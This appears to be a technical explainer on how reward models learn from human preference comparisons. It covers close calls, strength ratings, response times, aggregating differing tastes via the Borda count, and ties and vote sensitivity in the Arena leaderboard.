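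If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and annotators are unbiased, discarding close calls can only lose information. From nearly random labels over many similar pairs, the reward model correctly learns that the reward gap is small. The case for filtering is stronger when either condition fails. For example, a bias of 0.3 points toward the longer response would reverse a gap of 0.2 in favor of the shorter one, but would only reduce a gap of 2.2 to 1.9. Filtering also makes sense if training runs long enough for the model to memorize individual labels, or if the two responses are so similar that there is nothing to learn from them.

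*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) may describe such a failure. In that paper, wide-gap pairs trained a better model than the same number of narrow-gap pairs, a result the paper attributes to scoring errors by the AI evaluators. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes keeping narrow-gap pairs but using them to train the model to imitate the chosen response.

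If developers keep only the pairs on which three annotators agree, and each annotator prefers the more popular response with probability p, the odds in favor of that response rise from p/(1 − p) to the cube of that number, so every score gap in the filtered data is three times too large. The responses stay in the same order, but a model trained on these labels will be overconfident. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses. This doesn't require several votes, but a low value might mean that the pair is close, that the label is wrong, or that the model is wrong.

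A more careful form of active learning evaluates the whole set of comparisons together. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, selects the set that leaves the smallest region of plausible values for the model's weights. This favors pairs with varied features and uncertain outcomes, and avoids redundant comparisons. Shen and colleagues tested it against other selection rules on two datasets, using responses from three language models and selecting between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labeling in each round. D-optimal selection gave better and more stable results than picking the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% or those with the widest predicted gaps. But an existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment didn't include differences in taste or overlooked errors.

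*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose both the comparison and the annotator. This could help because the most informative annotator for a pair can depend on how close the pair is. Suppose one annotator's choices follow the true scores so closely that every gap is effectively doubled. On an evenly matched pair, this person's vote carries four times as much information about the gap as an ordinary annotator's. On a pair with a gap of 2.2, it carries about half as much as an ordinary annotator's, because this person's choice is nearly certain. Developers who want to measure gaps should therefore give their most consistent annotators the close calls.

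### Ties and strength ratings

If an annotator perceives the true gap between two responses plus some random noise, a forced choice shows only whether the total is positive. An interface could collect more information by letting the annotator either declare a tie when the total is near zero or rate its size.

The table shows how much this would help if annotators reported their feelings accurately and used the scale the same way. The tie option is set so that a third of votes on equal responses are ties.

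| Information about the gap, per vote | p = 0.55 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Choice with a tie option | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Perfectly fine strength rating | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On a close call, even a perfect rating supplies only about a third more information than a forced choice, because most of the uncertainty comes from the annotator's fluctuating impression. On a clear pair, it supplies nearly four times as much as a forced choice. A tie or a weak rating also marks an individual comparison as close, which a single forced choice can't do.

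Real ratings are less informative than this. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict larger gaps for preferences that appeared stronger. They used MultiPref, whose annotators marked each preference as clear or slight. Adding these ratings raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among each pair's four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Measuring agreement takes more of people's time, since several must rate each pair, but it doesn't depend on how one person interprets "slight".

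Strength ratings can also help developers decide which labels to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested models only on preferences that annotators had rated "much better", because people were less consistent when they repeated comparisons they had first rated "slightly better". Leaving close calls out of a test set raises the best accuracy a model can achieve on it.

### Response times

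People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both choices and response times, an annotator comparing two responses gathers noisy evidence. The running total drifts towards the better response at a speed proportional to the gap in value between the two. The annotator chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

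The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. If the average decision on an evenly matched pair takes one unit of time, then for a score gap d

average decision time = 2(2p − 1)/d

| Favorite's probability, p | Score gap | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.29 |

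Choices alone can barely separate the last two rows, since the favorite almost always wins in both, but the decision times differ by a third. On close calls, the times hardly vary with the strength of the preference, and they never indicate its direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, found the same pattern in simulations. Response times greatly improved the estimates when preferences were strong but added little when they were weak.

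Close calls also take longer to decide, which reduces the benefit of seeking them out. A vote at p = 0.55 carries 2.75 times as much information about the gap as one at p = 0.90, but only twice as much per unit of decision time. Li and colleagues ran further simulations with a fixed time budget, based on three datasets of real choices and response times. Targeting weak preferences worked less well than a method that ignored preference strength when selecting pairs, partly because close calls took longer and the algorithm couldn't reliably identify them in advance.

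In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the approach to neural-network reward models. They proved that, for linear reward models, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because p(1 − p) shrinks quickly. With response times, the error grows only polynomially. They designed their training loss so that small errors in predicting response times have little effect on the learned rewards. However, they assumed that everyone shares the same reward function, and they tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

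Response times may be most useful for close calls that come from differences in taste. Suppose half of a population chooses the short necklace answer 90% of the time and the other half chooses the long one 90% of the time. The overall split is even, but the average decision takes 0.73 units, compared with 1 if everyone found the answers equal. If the drift-diffusion model holds, response times can therefore distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, as the repeated judgments described earlier also can.

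Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turned this idea into an estimator. They weight each choice by a value calculated from its response time, so that the average over many people converges on the population's average gap. This works even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. They tested it on 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. With 5,000 decisions, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the individuals' preferences (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was consistent but small, since choices alone already came close. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result. A model that sees only examples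 of a new annotator's choices can't always adapt to that person's preferences, but it can if it also sees the response times.

These results depend on treating time as a measure of preference strength. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, so under their method a hasty annotator would appear to have strong preferences. Time also depends on length, since a 356-word answer takes longer to read than a 53-word one however strong the preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that annotators tend to skip the later parts of responses, and suggests treating abnormally fast reading as a possible sign of low-quality work.

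Kaufmann and colleagues tried to limit these problems by comparing each annotator's response times only with that person's other times. In simulations, their method needed only 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary reward model. On MultiPref, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. The researchers suspect that the extra questions annotators had to answer obscured the time they spent choosing. So the evidence for response times is good in simple choice tasks, but the method has not yet been shown to work on comparisons of long texts.

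### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers can also avoid close calls by pairing answers to different questions, since a good answer to one and a poor answer to another may be far apart in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, proved that under fairly general assumptions, this pairing widens the average score gap between the two answers and raises the share of labels that favor the better one.

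Suppose that quality gaps between responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and that average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies between responses to one prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts raises the standard deviation of the gaps to 1.4. By the approximation given earlier, the share of labels that favor the better response rises from 67% to 72%.

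Sun and colleagues then trained reward models on 40,000 simulated comparisons and used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and the method did no evident harm when they varied widely. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps in quality about as small as those in the deliberately similar set, so ordinary data collection might benefit from comparisons across prompts too.

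The same paper also proves a bound on the error in an estimated score gap. The bound grows as p approaches 0 or 1, which favors narrow gaps. Wider gaps make more of the labels correct, but it is hard to estimate the size of a gap when the winner is almost certain. Comparing across prompts should therefore help most when it turns close calls into moderately clear preferences.

Simulated annotators can compare any two responses because they already have a score for each. A person would have to decide whether an answer about necklaces is better than an answer about tax, and might judge which question was easier or more interesting instead. The resulting label could be very consistent without helping the model choose between two answers about necklaces. Comparing responses to different prompts also doesn't fit standard DPO, in which each response's score includes an unknown term that depends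 on the prompt. This term cancels out only when both responses answer the same prompt.

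## What a single reward model learns from people who differ

A reward model that gives every response one score has to turn opposing tastes into a single ranking. The loss function and the pairs that annotators happened to see usually determine how it does this, because developers seldom choose a rule themselves. The resulting ranking can put one response first even when another would serve people better on average.

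In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine an AI assistant for high-school students applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so after training the assistant mentions the grant less often.

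Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Answer A gives general advice, while answer B shortens it slightly to make room for the grant.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Richer students (60%) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Poorer students (40%) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But B has the higher average value, because the majority values it only slightly less than A, while the minority values it much more.

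### The Borda count

With two responses, the fitted scores rank the majority's choice higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two, the scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another from the pool. The name comes from a voting system in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it.

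For each pair, the slope of the loss with respect to a response's score is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best fit, these differences cancel out across all the pairs that contain the response, so its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

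The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. In real reward models, training on one response also changes the scores of similar responses, so the scores may follow the Borda count only roughly.

Now add answer C, which describes the grant and nothing else. Richer students value it at 0 and poorer students at 0.5. If people still choose without any randomness, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

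| Pair | Actual win rate of the first answer | Win rate predicted from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda counts are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C, so B now has the highest score. B moved ahead because everyone prefers it to C, while only the richer students prefer A to C. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, and the best-fitting scores rank B above A even though more students prefer A to B.

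In this case the compromise favors the answer with the higher average value, but that depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common in the pool, the scores favor A when C makes up less than 20% of it and B when C makes up more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also follows the Borda count, and give an example in which raising a third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The effect remains even with unlimited comparisons.

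To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On 306 questions, changing how often the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and on 136 it could alter the winner. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough to alter the ranking. The study assumed a model of choice to estimate the values and did not train a reward model on them, so the figures describe how fragile the Borda rule is on realistic patterns of opinion, rather than how often deployed systems go wrong.

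The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the richer students pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and A would win.

### When random choices reveal strength of feeling

So far everyone has chosen the answer they value more, however small the difference. Suppose instead that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the score gap between two answers equal to k times the gap in how much that person values them. When k is small, people choose almost at random.

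| k | Richer students who choose A over B | Poorer students who choose A over B | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | Almost 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 0% | 60% |

When k is 5, B wins comfortably. Richer students barely mind which answer they get, so their votes split almost evenly, while nearly all the poorer students vote for B. Randomness in people's choices limits how accurately a model can predict each one, but here it helps the model by giving people who care more a greater effect on the total. When the gaps in value are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, so A's win rate is close to ½ plus k/4 times the average gap. The curve flattens as the gaps grow, so someone who cares enormously counts about the same as someone who cares quite a lot.

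This works only if people make more "wrong" choices when they care less. If everybody clicked the wrong button 10% of the time, however much they cared, A would still win 58% of comparisons. This approach also treats consistency as a measure of how much a person cares, though a hurried annotator may care as much as a careful one.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives how the flattening distorts the fit. It assumes that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's own weights in which each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), which is smallest for the most decisive people. By this formula, someone whose score gaps are typically 10 points has about 1.9 times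 as much influence on the fit as someone whose gaps are typically 1 point, compared with 10 times as much in a plain average.

In the earlier example where a minority strongly preferred the long necklace answer, the short one won 51% of the time. That figure would stay the same if the minority preferred the long answer by 500 points instead of 5.

The fitted order does match the order of average values under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does when people's deviations from the average value are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, since students differ much more over A than over B. Aouad and colleagues showed that if the deviations are symmetric, so that strong feelings are as common on one side as on the other, the majority on every pair favors the response with the higher average value.

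Even then, the usual fit can go wrong because it compromises between pairs. One fix is to replace log loss with a loss that counts only how many choices the scores predict correctly. In simulations with artificial annotators modeled on real users, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%. The improvement is more convincing because the simulations did not impose symmetry, but the method has no guarantee without symmetry, which is missing on issues like the Pell Grant, where strong feelings are all on one side.

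### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

Suppose half of a population wants long summaries as strongly as the other half wants short ones. For any two summaries, one group's chance of choosing the first is p and the other's is 1 − p, so the overall split is always 50–50, just as it would be if everyone chose at random. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this argument to prove that one anonymous comparison per person can't identify the mix of tastes in a population, even with infinitely many people and every possible pair.

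Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the noise when people waver, personalizing when they have stable differences, and asking again or abstaining when they had no preference to report. Besides the repeated judgments described earlier, several other kinds of data can reveal stable differences.

One way to detect a split between two groups is to have each person choose once among three responses, which works even if people are anonymous. Suppose one group scores a long summary 3 points above a medium one and 6 points above a short one, and the other group has the reverse scores. Only 5% of people would choose the medium summary, whereas 33% would if everyone chose at random.

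Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. It says that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited data and these conditions:

- each person's choices follow the version of the Bradley–Terry model for several options, with scores that are weighted sums of features;
- extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's averages and higher moments to determine it, as they do for a normal distribution;
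- the features of the options vary freely in every direction around zero;
- people's tastes have no connection with which responses they see.

Some existing datasets may contain this information. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected show which response each person would have chosen from any three they ranked, but splitting the rankings into separate, anonymous pairs loses this information.

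Tastes that can be identified with unlimited data can still be hard to learn in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each made one choice. Their method for discovering groups predicted the preferences of both opposed personalities with 58% accuracy from three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% from pairs. Training on a large dataset with the true personality labels gave 76% and 77%.

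Developers can also collect several comparisons from each person. If a person's score is a weighted sum of features, their exact choice probabilities on enough varied pairs determine all the weights, but this takes at least as many pairs as there are features. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, as representing a response with 4,096 numbers. No annotator could supply exact choice probabilities for that many pairs. Fewer comparisons would do if people's tastes vary along only a few dimensions, such as length and tone, but that assumption doesn't follow from the theorem.

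Shirali and colleagues need only two comparisons from each person, which may be on different prompts. They train a model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two given choices, then enter the same choice as both inputs. If the prediction is higher than the square of the overall probability of that choice, people differ consistently on it, and the excess measures by how much. They use this to correct DPO for differences in taste. No one has to judge the same comparison twice, but the model has to extrapolate from two different comparisons to a repeated one.

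Another option is to ask for absolute judgments. Some reward models predict both an average score for a response and how much people's scores vary. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, since doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the win rates unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per response are enough to determine both, one recording whether it clears a low bar of quality and the other whether it clears a high bar. The proof assumes that scores are normally distributed, and in their experiments the labels came from other AI models.

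### Learning the average from unanimous panels

Suppose developers know which type of person made each choice and collect one vote from each type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that if the types are equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap is easy to recover from the pairs on which all types agree. The odds that a unanimous panel favors the first response equal the product of the types' individual odds, so the logarithm of the panel's odds is the sum of the types' score gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average.

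In the grant example with k = 5, a panel of three richer students and two poorer ones is unanimous only about 5% of the time, but when it is, the odds are roughly 4,900 to 1 that it chose B. This is because the richer students prefer A only weakly, so all three occasionally choose B by chance, while the poorer students prefer B so strongly that they almost never choose A.

This method discards the other 95% of panels. Shirali and colleagues proved that methods like DPO, which train the language model directly, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function for such a method that reliably leads to the best average has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires training and storing several models.

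In a simulation with three types of people, who liked long, short and medium-length texts, training on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of pairs. However, the researchers redrew the votes on each pair until they were unanimous, which would be very expensive with real people.

### How much average value can be lost

Anonymous comparisons don't determine which response has the highest average value, so every method that relies on them will sometimes choose a worse one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much worse the choice can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of the method's choice, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half the average value they could have had.

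They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same k. People are independent draws from the population, the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from a fixed pool, and the amount of data is unlimited. Let

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. Choosing the response with the highest pooled score guarantees a distortion of at most D².

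| k | Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | Best possible guarantee, D | Guarantee for the pooled score, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for the pooled score lies between the last two columns. For large k it is at least about k, which is twice the best possible guarantee. As in the grant example, better guarantees are possible when people choose more randomly, because their choices then carry more information about how strongly they feel.

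The lower bound comes from a population in which a small minority gets real value from one response, while everyone else finds that response worthless and the others very slightly useful. With the right group sizes, every response beats every other half the time, so the data can't show which one the minority needs. The loss should be much smaller in ordinary populations. In the grant example with k = 50, the pooled score picks A and the loss is a factor of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6, while D is 25.

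These results leave out the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. With the penalty, the pooled score's distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. The problem arises when annotators mostly compare responses with a popular one that the starting model hardly ever writes. The score is then fitted mainly to those comparisons and may be inaccurate for the responses that the model can produce. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the distortion can be as large when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to how Ouyang and colleagues collected their data.

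Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores, reaches the best possible guarantee, D, with or without the penalty. It looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the allowed distance from the starting point. Those other models include the one with the highest average value, so the result's average value can't be too far below that.

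### Majorities that form a circle

Three equal groups of people might rank three responses like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose each person ranks three responses consistently, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle could not happen if everyone shared the same Bradley–Terry scores, because A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. A cycle too large to be due to chance is therefore evidence that no single set of scores describes the population.

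No ranking can agree with all three majorities. By symmetry, a reward model fitted to these choices gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% win rate on every pair, so a population with firm and opposing views looks indifferent. A model trained by Nash learning without a penalty would produce each response a third of the time, so two people who asked the same question might get different answers by chance.

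The responses can have a clear order of average value even when the majority preferences form a circle. If the third group cares much more than the others, C comes first. Developers who want to maximize average value can therefore accept a response that loses some majority votes, but they need to know how strongly people feel.

Even when preferences don't form a circle, the pooled score may not be highest for the response that beats every other one head to head, which voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. In the three-answer grant example, A beat both B and C by 60 to 40 but came second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews such failures. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's 2024 point that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of related responses, and the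 set of responses changes as the model learns.

### Whether one score is defensible

The best argument for a single score is that a shared product needs a default. A system often has no information about who is asking, and Shirali and colleagues add that a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than satisfying each person's preferences. Personalized reward models need information about each user, so they too need a starting point for someone new.

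Averaging is a reasonable way to choose the default. Aouad and colleagues appeal to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the standard justification in economics for adding up people's utilities. Shirali and colleagues give a reason specific to comparisons. Adding 10 points to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices, so a sensible rule should still produce the same ranking. A weighted average meets this requirement, but a rule that maximizes the score of the worst-off person can change the ranking, because the added points may change who is worst off. Equal weights are the natural choice unless there is a reason to favor some people.

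A single default may also disappoint fewer people than the disagreement suggests. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged them all. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers see this as a failure of methods that keep only one winner. In their example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, and a system that always gives one hides the other.

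But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if those judgments had been independent, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses that a majority approved anyway. The result shows that people often accept several answers, so choosing one of them does less harm, but it doesn't show that different groups approve of different answers.

The reply to this defense is that standard training computes the Borda count, not the average. Developers adopted that rule by accident when they chose a convenient loss function. Under it, the advice on college grants can depend on how often an unrelated third answer appeared in the data, which people who favor averaging would not want. One possible merit of the rule is that it limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving way to such people could be dangerous. Developers who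 want that protection could choose it openly and decide how much to apply. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might prefer to give disadvantaged people more weight.

An accidental rule can affect safety too. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators picked the more helpful response in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 4% of the prompts. The model trained on helpfulness did so on 52%, and the combined model did so on 25%.

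## Records of data collection: how close the comparisons are

Close comparisons limit how accurate a reward model can be, but developers rarely publish records that show how many their datasets contain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods its developers used to collect it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early open chatbot, still has some of the most detailed figures from a developer. Public voting sites have released much newer data, but it comes from visitors rather than trained annotators.

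### Strength labels at Meta

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows the helpfulness model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons and the safety model's accuracy on held-out safety comparisons.

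| Annotator's label | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The bottom row shows that weak preferences were common. Overall accuracy on helpfulness was only 63.2%, so at least a third of the comparisons must have had one of the two weakest labels. For safety, the share must have been at least 56%.

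Accuracy would fall somewhat from the top row to the fourth even if every pair were equally close, because the choice and the strength label come from the same momentary impression. For example, if every pair has a score gap of 0.5, the better response wins 62% of all comparisons. If annotators also report a strong preference whenever they perceive a gap of more than 2 points in either direction, the better response wins 71% of the comparisons they label strong and 59% of those they label weak.

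The range in Meta's data is wider than that, so the pairs probably did differ in closeness. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other more often when the responses were more distinct, which is better evidence because a second annotator doesn't share the first one's passing impression. Accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models when Meta stopped collecting, so 54.7% isn't a ceiling.

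The share of pairs with the weakest label grew "dramatically" from batch to batch, while the share with the strongest label fell. Meta says this happened because the chatbot had improved, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. The batches also grew, and the last four supplied 55% of all comparisons, so these late, close pairs made up a large share of the finished dataset.

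Changes other than better responses may also have affected how often annotators felt unsure. Meta told annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and its reward models' scores suggest that the later prompts were harder. It also hired more annotators and deliberately collected more conversations with several turns.

### Why the two responses are often alike

Both responses in a pair usually come from the same model or from closely related models. Developers prefer this because models write differently from one another, and a reward model has to score the responses that the current model produces. Meta therefore collected new comparisons with its latest chatbot before each round of training. To keep the responses varied, it sampled the two in each pair from different versions of the chatbot and varied the amount of randomness in the sampling.

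Training tends to reduce this variety, because as a model learns to write high-scoring responses, any two responses sampled from it increasingly have the same strengths. If training halved the standard deviation of the score gaps from 2 to 1, the best achievable accuracy would fall from 78% to 67% by the earlier formula, even if the annotators didn't change.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* that annotators also have to break ties arbitrarily when they compare two generated videos of similar quality. Five annotators agreed 55% of the time when they compared clips, but 77% of the time when they gave single clips a pass or a fail. Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because the comparison task seems to have offered more than two answers. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for single clips, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

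Responses can also be alike on the points where people's preferences differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, comparing them cannot reveal this difference.

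Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Three of the four were hand-picked to differ in values, either traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

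Drawing more responses from the same model didn't help much. On average across the models, a set of four responses included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and one that emphasized security 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably increase the variety of values. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these rates to 60% and 53%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

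Some of the spread in people's scores must be due to chance. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two kinds of values, each score was the average of at most about seven choices, and someone who chose at random could easily look moderately traditional or moderately secular. The absence of traditional responses is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on the survey.

A near-even split can mean that people found the responses about equally good or that they had clear but opposing preferences, depending on which responses they saw. For example, a religious user and a secular user might each see little difference in quality between two secular replies about a loss. If one reply is religious, they may still split evenly, but each has a clear preference.

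### Win rates among current models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. By November 22, 2026, it had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 text models (Arena, 2026). It fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model rather than to each response, and reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one log-odds unit is about 174 points.

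The table shows what the scores imply for the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, against four others. A tie counts as half a win.

| Opponent | Lead in points | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 26 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 222 | 78% |

By the calculation used earlier for close calls, establishing which of the two leaders people prefer would take about 9,500 head-to-head votes. In a version of the ranking from a few days earlier, the leader had only 4,273 votes against all opponents combined, and Arena gave its score a margin of error of 10 points. Arena also publishes each model's rank spread, the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow. The tenth-place model's spread ran from 4th to 21st.

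Models' scores differ partly because of presentation. When Arena adjusted an older ranking for length and style, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Two models might therefore score equally even though one has weaker content, because its formatting is better.

### What a tie means

Arena publishes its ranking both with and without ties, so the share of ties can be calculated from the difference in vote counts. About 24% of votes were ties among the ten leading models of mid-November 2026, compared with 32% for Claude 3 Opus and 34% for Llama 3 70B, both from 2024.

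The newer models' responses do not necessarily differ more. The site, then called LMArena, introduced a new voting interface in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), and a different layout may change how readily people declare a tie. The count may also include votes that both responses were bad, which were probably more common when models were weaker. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another voting platform that avoids this ambiguity by offering "both good" and "both bad" as separate choices.

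Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties show that two models are equally good. They used three datasets with about 160,000 votes in total, of which 30–40% were ties. Most rating systems respond to a tie by moving the two models' ratings closer together. When the researchers updated the ratings only after wins and losses, the ratings became better at predicting the next vote, even though the votes being predicted still included ties. The relative improvement averaged between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

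The researchers then used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, with ties only 4–11% less likely in the tenth of votes where the gap was largest.

So a tie can be good evidence that two responses are close in quality, even though it is weak evidence about the models. If a strong and a weak chatbot both correctly name the capital of France, the user has no reason to prefer either answer, though the strong chatbot would easily win on a difficult proof.

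### How two votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check the result.

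| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, for chatbots that search the web | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
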